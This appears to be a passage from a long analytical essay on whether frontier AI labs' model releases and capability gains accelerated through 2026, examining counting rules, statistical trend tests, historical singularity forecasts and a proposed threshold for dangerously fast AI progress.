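SwiftAlerts agreed with Mollick that only Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up. Its count covers 44 releases, including eight from Google, seven from Meta and five from DeepSeek. It leaves out several active developers, such as xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba and Mistral. SwiftAlerts calculates each lab's annual rate as its total releases over the previous four quarters. By the second quarter of 2026, that rate was six for Anthropic, five for OpenAI, four for Google and two for DeepSeek.

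This is fairly weak support for Mollick's claim. Six and five releases a year correspond to intervals of 61 and 73 days, about twice as long as Segreto's for the same two companies, so SwiftAlerts evidently used a stricter definition of a flagship. With fewer releases counted, a single one can change the result, and Google ended only one release a year behind OpenAI. SwiftAlerts classed Google's rise as a late catch-up because it all came in one quarter. That is reasonable, but the start of an acceleration would look the same at that point.

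Google's later releases didn't settle the matter. When the company unveiled Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September, Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, noted that it followed a long gap at the top of Google's range. Google had meanwhile kept updating its smaller Flash models, and had replaced version 3.7 with 3.8 by 8 October, according to its API release notes (Google, 2026). Argon became generally available on 13 October. Kavukcuoglu then announced two more Gemini 4 models, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) on 10 November and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) on 18 November. Google looks slow in 2026 if the measurement includes the gap before Argon, but counting from 13 October, it released three models in just over five weeks.

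Meta had also returned to the frontier after a slowdown in its releases. Stanford HAI attributes Meta's flat scores on Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, to that slowdown. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 among the launches of early July, along with Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 on the company's Intelligence Index, on which only two labs had a model above 50 in early June. The best version of GPT-5.6 scored 59, so Meta was not in the lead, but it was close enough for Muse Spark 1.1 to count as a frontier model. Segreto and SwiftAlerts both describe Meta as silent since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Segreto's statement that it had released no frontier model for fifteen months was out of date when he made it.

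Google and Meta each had a long gap followed by new models. Trouble with a particular generation of models could cause that pattern, and it is weak evidence about whether either company has a feedback loop. Mollick's comparison would be much stronger if the other labs had held a steady pace while Anthropic and OpenAI accelerated.

### The second half of 2026

Most published counts end in June or July 2026, but the labs' own announcements extend the series for Anthropic and OpenAI into the autumn. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list the launch of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November, as Rojas reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

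The table below uses two rules for counting releases from these dates. The first includes every new general-purpose language model, even small and cheap ones, but excludes specialist models such as those for coding or biology. The second includes a model only if it became the most capable one that the company offered to the general public. Both rules count launches on the same day as one release.

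| Lab and rule | Late 2025 to mid-2026 | Mid-2026 to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, every model | 36 days (6 intervals) | 22 days (6 intervals) |
| OpenAI, every model | 42 days (5 intervals) | 26 days (5 intervals) |
| Anthropic, best model only | 49 days (4 intervals) | 77 days (2 intervals) |
| OpenAI, best model only | 70 days (3 intervals) | 66 days (2 intervals) |

The average interval between releases fell by nearly 40 per cent at both companies when every model is counted, but when only the best models are counted, it rose at Anthropic and hardly changed at OpenAI. Two intervals are far too few to establish that Anthropic slowed down. Its earlier average was also pulled down by a single interval of 12 days, between Claude Opus 4.8 and the first model in the new and more powerful Fable line. But the release dates of the best models provide no evidence that either company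 was still accelerating.

Much of the difference comes from how the companies launched their smaller models. In July OpenAI released the three sizes of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) on the same day, so they count as one release. In September it released GPT-6 Astra first, then GPT-6 Sol and Luna 19 days later, and GPT-6.1 Sol a week after that. Anthropic also spread out its 5.5 generation, releasing Opus on 22 September, Sonnet on 28 September and Haiku on 7 October. A company that launches three models over two weeks instead of on one day has shorter intervals, but hasn't necessarily done more research. Anthropic's Opus models, taken alone, show no clear acceleration. The intervals after Opus 4.5 were 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days.

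Impressions of the pace also changed quickly. On 3 September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals. Over the next 75 days, OpenAI released new general-purpose models on four more dates.

The choice of launch date can reverse a short trend. OpenAI gave a limited group access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026) and made it generally available on 9 July. If GPT-5.6 is dated by general availability, it came 76 days after GPT-5.5 and 56 days before GPT-6 Astra, so the interval shrank. If it is dated by the preview, the intervals are 63 and 69 days, so the interval grew. Anthropic's Fable 5 is hard to date for a different reason. The company launched it on 9 June, suspended access on 12 June and restored it on 1 July.

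### Signs of a plateau

The most direct evidence that releases have stopped accelerating comes from *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* by the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026). He counted the major labs' models in the Artificial Analysis catalogue from November 2025 to August 2026 and found about 20 a month, with no upward or downward trend.

Tunguz's 20 models a month is nearly six times the rate in Segreto's count for 2026, so most of them can't be flagships. A flat total could hide a rise in flagships and a fall in minor models. But Keenable's list also levels off. Its number of releases grew by 162 per cent in 2024 and 53 per cent in 2025. If releases continued at the January to July pace for the rest of 2026, the year's total would be about 94, an increase of only 12 per cent.

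The flat monthly counts and Segreto's shrinking intervals may both be right. His 14-day figure is an average for all of 2025. If labs sped up during that year and then held a constant pace from November, the average interval for 2026 would still be shorter than for 2025, even though releases were no longer accelerating.

A plateau that began in late 2025 is at least as plausible as continued acceleration, based on the evidence up to August. Anthropic and OpenAI did release models more often in the autumn, after Tunguz's count ended, though mostly by adding smaller models between the large ones. A plateau in releases would not mean the kind of stall Newport expected. Tunguz calculates from scores on the Artificial Analysis index that the best models in August were two-thirds "smarter" than those of the previous November.

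## How counting rules and chance can produce a shrinking interval

The published counts for 2026 differ partly because they are based on different rules. A counting rule can shorten the average interval even if every lab keeps to its old schedule, and so can chance when there are only a few releases to average.

### Pooling labs and product lines

If three labs each release a model every 90 days, the pooled interval is 30 days. With seven such labs it is about 13 days. Release rates add up, so intervals combine like this:

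1 / pooled interval = 1 / interval of first lab + 1 / interval of second lab + ...

If an industry grew from three labs to seven, it would appear to release models more than twice as often, even if no lab had become faster. Segreto himself calls the pooled trend largely a "composition effect" and notes that adding Alibaba, Mistral, Z.AI and MiniMax shortens the interval further.

The formula can also be used to estimate roughly which labs produced the speedup. Anthropic's and OpenAI's average intervals in 2024, 116 and 103 days, combine to 55 days, so the two companies made slightly more than half of the releases behind that year's pooled interval of 29 days. In 2026 their intervals of 29 and 35 days combine to 16 days, so they made half of the releases behind a pooled interval of 8 days. The other five labs together therefore increased their output about as much as Anthropic and OpenAI did.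 Some of that increase came from labs that had barely started in 2024, but it still counts against Mollick's claim that only Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up.

The same arithmetic applies inside a company. If a lab updates one product line every 60 days and then adds two more lines on the same schedule, its average interval between releases falls from 60 days to 20. Anthropic already had its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku lines when it added Fable in June 2026. 新智元 reported that Anthropic's average interval had dropped from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 in the second, but the launches it used as examples, Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, were 57 and 60 days apart.

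A broad enough counting rule mostly measures how many variants a lab publishes. Keenable's list includes 32 releases from the French developer Mistral, 27 from Anthropic and 26 from Google.

### Version numbers and model families

Point releases cause a similar problem. Between November 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5. Someone who considered 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 too minor to count would see gaps of 242 and then 60 days between the remaining three, and would conclude that Anthropic had started releasing models four times as fast. The full series of six shows no clear trend. The table applies four counting rules to Anthropic's releases between 24 November 2025 and 9 November 2026.

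| What counts as a release | Earlier average | Later average |
|---|---|---|
| Every general-purpose model | 36 days (6 intervals) | 22 days (6 intervals) |
| Every Opus model | 62 days (3 intervals) | 59 days (2 intervals) |
| Only Opus 4.5, 5 and 5.5 | 242 days (1 interval) | 60 days (1 interval) |
| The first model with each new version number, from 4.6 on | 41 days (3 intervals) | 51 days (3 intervals) |

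Each rule is defensible, but depending on which one is used, Anthropic's releases appear to be speeding up a lot, speeding up somewhat, holding steady or slowing down. A higher version number also doesn't always mean a more capable model. Fable 5.2 came out seven weeks after Opus 5.5 and is the more capable of the two.

The average interval also depends on whether models released together are counted separately. The animated chart of OpenAI and Anthropic releases had 42 models, or 44 with GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which OpenAI launched the same day, as 新智元 notes. If a lab launches three models together every 90 days and each counts separately, its average interval is 30 days, though its customers still wait 90 days between launches. Counting a same-day family once, as Segreto does, avoids this but makes staggered launches like those of autumn 2026 look like acceleration.

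Following a single product name doesn't solve the problem either, because companies reuse names. In the GPT-5.6 family of July 2026, Sol was the only model with the highest reasoning setting, according to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*. By November, OpenAI was calling GPT-6.2 Astra its "new frontier model" and Sol its model "for everyday work", in an announcement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. A series of Sol launches would start with the company's best model and end with its second best.

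Repeating the analysis under several counting rules is a sensible precaution. Epoch AI did this with four versions of its data when it looked for acceleration in capability. In one, it kept only the mainline numbered releases of three labs. In another, it drew a straight line between successive record scores, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. Its main conclusions held in all four versions, whereas conclusions drawn from Anthropic's release intervals would change with the counting rule.

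### How much could be chance

Engineers have a similar question about machines, which is whether breakdowns are becoming more frequent or only seem to be. Hexagon's *Time Series Analysis*, a guide to maintenance software, recommends the Laplace trend test. If releases arrive at random at a constant rate, their dates scatter evenly over the period of observation, and the average date should be close to the midpoint. If releases are speeding up, more of them fall late in the period and the average moves past the midpoint. The test expresses that distance in standard errors:

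U = (average release date − T/2) / (T / √(12n))

T is the length of the period in days, n is the number of releases, and dates are counted in days from the start of the period. If releases occur at a constant rate, U falls between −2 and 2 about 95 per cent of the time, and a value above 2 suggests acceleration. If the period is chosen to end on the day of a release, that release's date necessarily equals T, so the average excludes it and n is reduced by one.

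The Opus models that followed Opus 4.5 launched 73, 143, 185, 242 and 302 days after it. Without the last launch, the average is day 161. The midpoint of the 302-day period is day 151, and the standard error is 44 days. U is therefore 0.2, which is no evidence of a trend. Minitab's *What is a trend test?* explains that such a result means only that there is "not enough evidence to reject" a constant rate. According to *trend_test*, the documentation for a function in the statistical language R, the Laplace test is optimal for detecting a rate that changes exponentially. It is not designed for intervals that shrink toward a finite date, as they would in a strong feedback loop.

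Comparing two average intervals, as most commentators do, is subject to the same uncertainty. If releases come at random, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two averages has a standard error of about √(1/m + 1/n), where m and n are the numbers of intervals. With five intervals in one period and eight in the other, that is 0.57. A halving of the average changes the logarithm by 0.69, or only 1.2 standard errors, and a lab whose underlying rate never changed would show a fall that large about one time in ten. For a halving to equal two standard errors, each period needs about 17 intervals. A lab whose average interval fell from 60 days to 30 would take more than four years to produce that many.

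A false alarm becomes more likely as the number of labs increases. If seven labs released models at constant rates, there would be about an even chance that at least one seemed to halve its interval, and that lab would probably get the attention.

Chance probably doesn't explain all of the shortening since 2024, though. Between 2024 and early 2026, the average interval fell by roughly 1.9 standard errors for Anthropic and 1.5 for OpenAI, based on about three intervals at the start and five at the end. Together, the falls amount to about 2.4 standard errors, so both companies probably did start releasing models more often. The evidence for a further change during 2026 is much weaker.

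Longer lists still leave the trend uncertain. The release rate on Keenable's list rose by 13 per cent in 2026, but the range within two standard errors of that estimate runs from a fall of about 20 per cent to a rise of almost 60 per cent. That range includes both no growth and a repeat of the 53 per cent growth in releases seen in 2025. In Segreto's count, the rate rose by 78 per cent between 2025 and 2026, which is almost exactly two standard errors from no change.

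These calculations assume that each release is independent of the others. According to 新智元, four Chinese labs released flagship models in the week before the 2026 Spring Festival, and four did so again between 20 and 24 April. If labs time their launches around the same holiday or around each other, a pooled count contains less independent information than its size suggests, and the true uncertainty is larger than calculated.

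Regular schedules make a change in the interval easier to detect. For random arrivals, the standard deviation of the intervals is about equal to their average. The Opus intervals average 60 days with a standard deviation of only 12, or 0.2 times the average. The standard error shrinks in proportion. For a comparison of five intervals with eight, all as regular as these, it would be about 0.12 instead of 0.57, and a halving would be six standard errors. About a dozen Opus launches could then be enough to tell whether the interval had halved. The same adjustment to the Laplace result raises U from 0.2 to 1.1, still short of 2.

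A cruder check makes no assumption about regularity. The five Opus intervals form ten pairs, and the later interval is shorter in seven of them. If the intervals were in random order, the later one would be shorter in at least seven pairs 24 per cent of the time.

Few labs release models that regularly across all their products. OpenAI's launches from July 2026 were 56, then 19, then 7 days apart, so the wider margins are more accurate when every model is counted.

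### Intervals that haven't finished

An average of completed intervals leaves out the one still running, and long intervals are the most likely to still be running. An interval that starts in 2026 and ends by mid-July can't be longer than about six and a half months, however slow the lab has become. In SwiftAlerts' data, Meta released no frontier model after April 2025, so its average completed interval hadn't changed by June 2026. SwiftAlerts avoided this problem by plotting releases per year, which fell to zero for Meta.

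People also tend to count releases just after a big one. Segreto's data ends on 16 July with the launch of Kimi K3, and the animated chart went viral on 22 September, when OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models. This timing matters most when there are few releases to count. Anthropic launched three models in the 84 days from the start of July to 22 September, the last on the final day. Dividing 84 by three gives an interval of 28 days. Under the Hexagon correction for a period that ends at an event, only two launches count and the interval is 42 days, only four days shorter than the 46 days that 新智元 reported for the first half of the year.

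The opposite mistake is to treat the current, unfinished interval as complete, which understates its length. The Laplace test avoids both mistakes if T runs to the day of the count rather than to the latest release. A long gap after the latest release then lowers U, as it should.

### One model a day

Segreto's forecast of a new frontier model every day by 2029 assumes that his 8-day interval halves every year. Elsewhere in the article, he says this will happen around 2030. The data can't distinguish between those dates. If his releases from 2023 to 2026 arrived at random at an exponentially growing rate, they would be compatible with daily releases starting at any time from late 2028 to 2035. The releases from 2025 and 2026 alone would give a range from late 2027 to never.

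新智元 reports that Emad Mostaque, repeating a remark by someone he called Alex, forecast daily releases by early 2027. For OpenAI and Anthropic to reach that rate by the end of January, their release interval would have to halve every month, much faster than the current trend of halving every year and a half.

Segreto attributes part of the latest halving to a "one-time unlock", when labs began to ship point releases instead of saving their improvements for an annual flagship. A lab that goes from annual to quarterly releases cuts its interval from 365 days to 91, and then the interval stops falling. In a pooled count, a series of these switches can look like a lasting trend. If seven labs make the switch one after another, the pooled interval goes from 52 days to 37, 28, 23, 19, 17, 15 and finally 13, where it stays. An observer halfway through would see several years of steady acceleration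 and no sign that it was about to end.

A lab could shorten the interval again by going from quarterly releases to monthly and then weekly ones, but it would be dividing the same progress into smaller pieces, and it would have to support every model it released. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT and Codex for 14 October, 174 days later, which 新智元 cites as an unusually short life. A company that released one model a day and kept each for that long would be running 174 models at once. Segreto thinks the next halving of the interval will need a new mechanism, such as faster training runs or research that automates itself. If so, continued shrinkage would be better evidence for a feedback loop than the shrinkage so far.

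### Kurzweil's milestones

Shrinking intervals have been used to support large claims before. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that technological change was accelerating toward a "singularity" around 2045. One of his main exhibits was *Countdown to Singularity*, a chart that plots how long ago each milestone in the history of life and technology happened against the time until the next one. Both axes go up in powers of ten (Kurzweil 2006). The first milestones were billions of years apart and the latest only decades or years, and on these axes they fall roughly along a straight line.

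*The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005) noted that the line on Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the present. It extended the line to the previous month and found that inventions on the scale of the computer should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that the plot could not validly be extended, because an axis that measures time before the present can't continue into the future. He said the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past.

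Kurzweil presented the milestones as coming from 15 independent lists. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had collected much of the data, objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that the lists all came from his own articles. One list consisted of Modis's own guesses, another had arrived without dates, which he filled in himself, and the fifteenth was an average of 13 of the others.

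Even with the data taken at face value, the forecast depended on the choice of curve. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, fitted an exponential curve to the milestones and got one every six days by 2022, with infinite change less than a year later. An S-shaped curve fitted slightly better and put the next milestone in 2033. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found an almost perfect fit with a third formula:

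milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

This reaches infinity in 2029. It also implies about five milestones between 1995 and 2026. The latest list by Modis, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has one milestone after the Internet in that period, the emergence of AI in 2023. That milestone came ten years earlier than he had forecast, and he now expects the next one around 2050.

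The excellent fit may reflect how people compile such lists more than it reflects history. A 2006 blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, points out that people who want to cover billions of years and still include recent events tend to spread the events evenly over powers of ten. Events 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago are 900 and 90 years apart, so the intervals shrink in proportion to the distance from the present. Korotayev's formula expresses only that proportion, and his constant of about 2 means that each milestone is roughly half as far from 2029 as the one before. The same blogger had earlier offered another explanation for the last two thousand years, that more people make more breakthroughs. Pooling more labs shortens release intervals in the same way.

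The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, found the same halving in his own list, which runs from the spread of modern humans 40,000 years ago to the World Wide Web and converges around 2040. He then cast doubt on the pattern by suggesting that a historian in 1525 could have found a similar one. That historian could have started from printing in about 1444, added the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and concluded that history would converge around 1540. Schmidhuber proposed that people and societies may give equal amounts of memory to ever longer stretches of the past, which would make important events always seem to be speeding up. He also admitted that he was born in 1963, would like to see the convergence himself, and might be picking patterns that fit that wish.

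Modis had raised the same possibility after someone told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet and belonged on his list. He later answered that people should remember the most important milestones, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six since the Renaissance, a period too recent for anyone to have forgotten a major one. But six milestones are very few for forecasting the next century, and Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 could have made the same argument about printing and America.

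Modis also drew the opposite conclusion from shrinking intervals, arguing that product cycles get shorter when a technology is nearly exhausted. He estimated from the gaps between versions of Windows that Windows would be 70 to 80 per cent exhausted by 2012. On the same scale, Anthropic's technology would have been about 90 per cent exhausted in early 2026, when its interval had fallen to a quarter of its 2024 length. That is hard to reconcile with how much its models have improved since. The Windows trend didn't last either, as Windows 11 came more than six years after Windows 10.

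Release dates are better data than historical milestones because companies record them at the time. But people compiling a list choose with hindsight which old models still count as flagships. Segreto lists 22 per cent as many releases as Keenable for 2024, 29 per cent for 2025 and 42 per cent for 2026. Hindsight could produce that rise if compilers have forgotten minor models from two years ago but still consider last month's important. However, the figure for 2023 is 38 per cent, and the two counts cover different labs, so this is only weak evidence. A list kept since 2023 under a rule fixed in advance would be a much better test.

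## Intervals between steps in capability

Raw release counts mix major advances with minor variants, so many people propose counting only the releases that advance the frontier. One rule counts a model only if it sets a record on a chosen index, and another requires a minimum gain, such as three points. Both exclude cheap variants and models that only catch up, without requiring anyone to judge which version numbers matter. But the results still vary greatly with the index and the exact rule.

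### Time between records

Keenable lists 223 releases and also gives a stricter count of the 27 models that took the lead on an index from the site temperature2. The average of the five most recent gaps between these leading models was 147 days at the end of 2024, 16 at the end of 2025 and 28 in July 2026.

The fall looks large partly because the averages cover very different lengths of time. Five gaps averaging 147 days add up to two years, which probably include the long period when GPT-4 was the leading model. The 16-day average covers less than three months, so it reflects only one busy autumn.

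The same statistic looks much calmer when calculated from Epoch AI's table of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Average of the latest five gaps between records | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| temperature2 index | 147 days | 16 days | 28 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 58 days | 48 days | 41 days |

Between the end of 2024 and July 2026, the interval between steps in capability fell by about 80 per cent on one index and 30 per cent on the other. In the first half of 2026, it rose on one index and fell on the other.

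The time between records is also how long a model stays in the lead. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year and that o1 had the next-longest lead, at a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Tunguz (2026) puts the average at 41 days, and AIgazine reports an average of about 35 days on the voting site Arena.

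These estimates use different indexes, and some are means while others are medians. In Epoch's table, the 16 completed stays from Claude 3 Opus onward have a median of 48 days and a mean of 52. Including GPT-4's stay raises the mean to 70 days but the median only to 49. None of these averages can show acceleration by itself, because each combines several years into one number.

The top model changes more often than the leading company. Of the 12 ECI records set between o1 in December 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, seven were set by an OpenAI model replacing another OpenAI model. OpenAI held the lead for 180 days before Fable 5, although none of its models kept it for more than 56 days.

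### From GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5

The records at the end of that period show that a single step reveals little about the rate of progress. The last column below gives each gain divided by the time it took, in points per year.

| Record model | Release date | ECI score | Days since last record | Gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | – | – | – |
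| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 56 | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 28 | 2.3 | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 49 | 3.2 | 23.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 47 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

The best score rose by 7.4 points over the whole 180-day period, or 15 points a year, close to Epoch's longer trend of 14. But someone who looked only at the latest step would have concluded in March that progress had become four times as fast, and in June that it had slowed by three-quarters.

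Measurement error accounts for some of this. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range much wider than the gain of 0.8. Dividing the gain by a short time magnifies the error. If the measured difference between two models is wrong by one point, the implied rate is wrong by 13 points a year when the models are 28 days apart, and by 2 when they are 180 days apart.

The next two records were spaced even less regularly. At least 20 models in Epoch's table came out between Fable 5 and the middle of August, but none beat it. Anthropic then set a record with Claude Fable 5.1, launched on 2 September (李, 2026, *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*), and OpenAI set another with GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives their ECI scores as 164 and 166. The intervals were therefore 85 days and one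 day, and the second step, two points in one day, implies a rate of about 730 points a year.

The 85-day interval was the longest since March 2025, but it was hardly a sign of stagnation. Epoch's trend line, fitted to records up to Fable 5, reached 165.3 on the day Astra came out, and Astra scored slightly above that. However, Astra's score comes from a later version of the index, on which at least one older model scored about a point higher than it had before.

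### Why records become smaller and more frequent

Labs can divide the same progress into more releases, and counting only records doesn't correct for this, because most of the extra releases can be records too. Suppose a lab's best internal model improves steadily by 15 points a year, and the lab releases its latest version at regular intervals. Every release is then a record, however small the gain.

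| Days between releases | Gain per release | Days between records | Days between gains of at least 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 4.9 points | 120 | 120 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 60 | 120 |
| 30 | 1.2 | 30 | 90 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 7 | 77 |

The interval between records falls from 120 days to 7 with no change in the rate of progress. Competition has the same effect. Counting only records excludes labs that are behind, but an extra lab at the frontier shortens the interval just as it would in a count of all labs' releases.

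Epoch's records roughly fit this pattern. From o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, new records came 66 days apart on average and added 2.7 points each. From GPT-5 to Fable 5, they came 44 days apart and added 1.8 points each. Both numbers fell by about a third, so the rate of progress stayed at 15 points a year.

That result depends on which release divides the two periods. Two months after GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scored only 0.3 points more. If the second period starts with GPT-5 Pro instead, the rate rises from 13 points a year to 18. Epoch's data are compatible with some acceleration, but the shorter intervals are evidence of it only if the gains do not shrink.

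Random error in scores adds further records. If 20 equally capable models had scores that differed only by chance, about 3.6 of them would set a record on release, on average, including the first. With 100 models, the average would be about 5.2. These records become rarer as the list grows, so they wouldn't look like acceleration for long, but they do add small steps that reflect no progress.

### Requiring a minimum gain

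Requiring a minimum gain excludes most of these small steps. In late May 2026, Mollick shared a timeline with such a minimum. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic and OpenAI Accelerate Breakthrough Model Gains* (2026) describes it as including only OpenAI and Anthropic models that scored at least three points above their predecessors on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On this timeline, the two companies appeared to be speeding up.

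Tunguz used the same index and the same three points, but counted gains in the best score from any lab. Between November 2025 and August 2026, he found a median gap of about 3.5 months between these large steps, with smaller ones in between. His sample covers nine and a half months, so it can contain only two or three gaps of that length, too few to show whether they were shrinking.

Mollick and Tunguz could both be right, because a model can be much better than its predecessor without being the best available. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by 5 points on Epoch's index but never led it, because GPT-5.2 Pro had already scored 0.1 points higher. Opus 4.6 therefore counts as a step when models are compared with their predecessors, but not when they are compared with the frontier. Comparing models with their predecessors is better suited to finding a feedback loop inside one company, although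 a lab can also improve quickly by copying its rivals' methods.

It also matters whether the three points must come in a single jump, as they appear to in Tunguz's count. Of the 12 ECI records from o1 to Fable 5, only o1 itself and GPT-5.5 Pro, 16 months later, beat the previous record by at least three points. In those 16 months the best score rose by 19 points, almost all in smaller steps. Under a single-jump rule, a lab that starts releasing more often can appear to have stopped making large advances.

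The last column of the earlier table uses a better rule, which lets small gains add up until they reach three points. If capability rises by 15 points a year, a three-point gain takes 73 days, and the average interval can't stay below that however often labs release models. A long run of much shorter intervals would therefore be evidence of faster progress.

Even this rule is unreliable when there are few steps. Applied to Epoch's table from o1-mini onward, it identifies six steps: o1, o3, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. The intervals are 96, 120, 174, 65, 84 and 49 days. The first three average 130 days and the last three 66, so anyone who made this calculation in May 2026, when Mollick posted his timeline, would have found that steps seemed to be coming about twice as often.

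GPT-5 missed the cutoff by only 0.06 points. If o3 had scored a tenth of a point lower, the rule would have counted GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 Pro, and most of the later choices would have changed too. The intervals would have been 96, 120, 113, 103, 79 and 77 days, averaging 110 days for the first three and 86 for the last three. A tenth of a point is well within the uncertainty, since Epoch's 90 per cent interval for o3's score is more than three points wide. In both sequences, the next qualifying model was GPT-6 Astra, which came 133 days after GPT-5.5 Pro, a longer interval than any of the previous three.

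### Disagreements about what is a record

Revisions to an index can create and remove records after the fact. When Fable 5 came out, Epoch scored it at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160, according to ProPakistani. In the data behind Epoch's study of how long models lead, Fable 5 had 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.3, so Fable 5 was no longer a record model. By 1 September it led again, by 0.8 points. Epoch regularly adds benchmarks to the index, including seven that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in early July. If Fable 5 is not counted as a record, the interval between GPT-5.5 Pro and the next record model is 132 days instead of 47.

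Scores on the Artificial Analysis index have changed between versions, so a fair comparison requires every score to come from the same version. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had tied with the newer Fable 5.1 and scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet the company's page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists it at 57. A timeline combining these scores would place Astra about eight points below a model from three months earlier.

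A single score can also hide differences between subjects. Lee found that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Astra would therefore be left out of a count of records in software engineering, which is arguably more relevant to a research feedback loop.

People who use the models every day may see yet another sequence. Willison recalls that the model widely regarded as best changed four times in November 2025, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 Codex Max and then Opus 4.5. He thinks most practitioners would agree that Opus 4.5 stayed on top for the next couple of months. Gemini 3 Pro set the only ECI record in November, and Opus 4.5 scored three points lower.

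Higher scores may partly reflect work aimed at the benchmarks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which six AI developers compete for customers and funding. A gap opened between scores and customer satisfaction when benchmarks rewarded different abilities from those customers needed, and developers learned that aiming at benchmarks raised their scores faster. Keeping the test questions private narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not as evidence about particular companies.

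There is some direct evidence that a model can lead an index without being good at a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

### A threshold based on the rate of improvement

Measuring gains over a minimum period deals with several of these problems. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) takes this approach in proposing a single definition of dangerously fast AI progress to fit the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Under this definition, a company crosses the threshold when a model causes AI progress to run at five times its earlier trend for at least three months.

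The factor of five comes from OpenAI's policy, which refers to a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling of the rate of progress, such as two years' worth of progress in one year. Three months at five times the usual rate produce 15 months' worth of progress, which is 12 months more than usual. A year at double the usual rate produces the same gain. Google DeepMind's policy mentions only a substantial acceleration, so it is compatible with either.

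To measure progress, Anterola and colleagues compare a company's latest frontier model with an earlier one from the same company. For this purpose a frontier model is one that beats all the company's previous models on the index, preferably the ECI. If C is a model's score and t its release date, the rate of improvement for the company's nth frontier model is

rate = (C(n) − C(n−1)) / (t(n) − t(n−1))

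The company crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times the baseline and the two models are at least three months apart. The baseline comes from a fixed past period, such as 2024. If that period moved forward as new data came in, a steady acceleration would keep raising the baseline, and the company might never cross the threshold.

A company that releases a frontier model every two months could never satisfy the three-month condition, however fast it progressed. Anterola and colleagues therefore allow a comparison with the model k releases back:

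rate = (C(n) − C(n−k)) / (t(n) − t(n−k))

If the rate of improvement isn't falling, the smallest k that gives a gap of at least three months is enough. Extra releases within that gap then make little difference to the result.

Anterola and colleagues tested the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in a system card on 7 April 2026. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Mythos scored 161 and Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, scored 152. That gap was too short, so they compared Mythos with Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 in November 2025. Mythos gained 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year, which gives a ratio of 2.66. Measured from Opus 4.6, the ratio would have been 3.29. Anthropic's models were improving much faster than before, but the ratio was well below the threshold.

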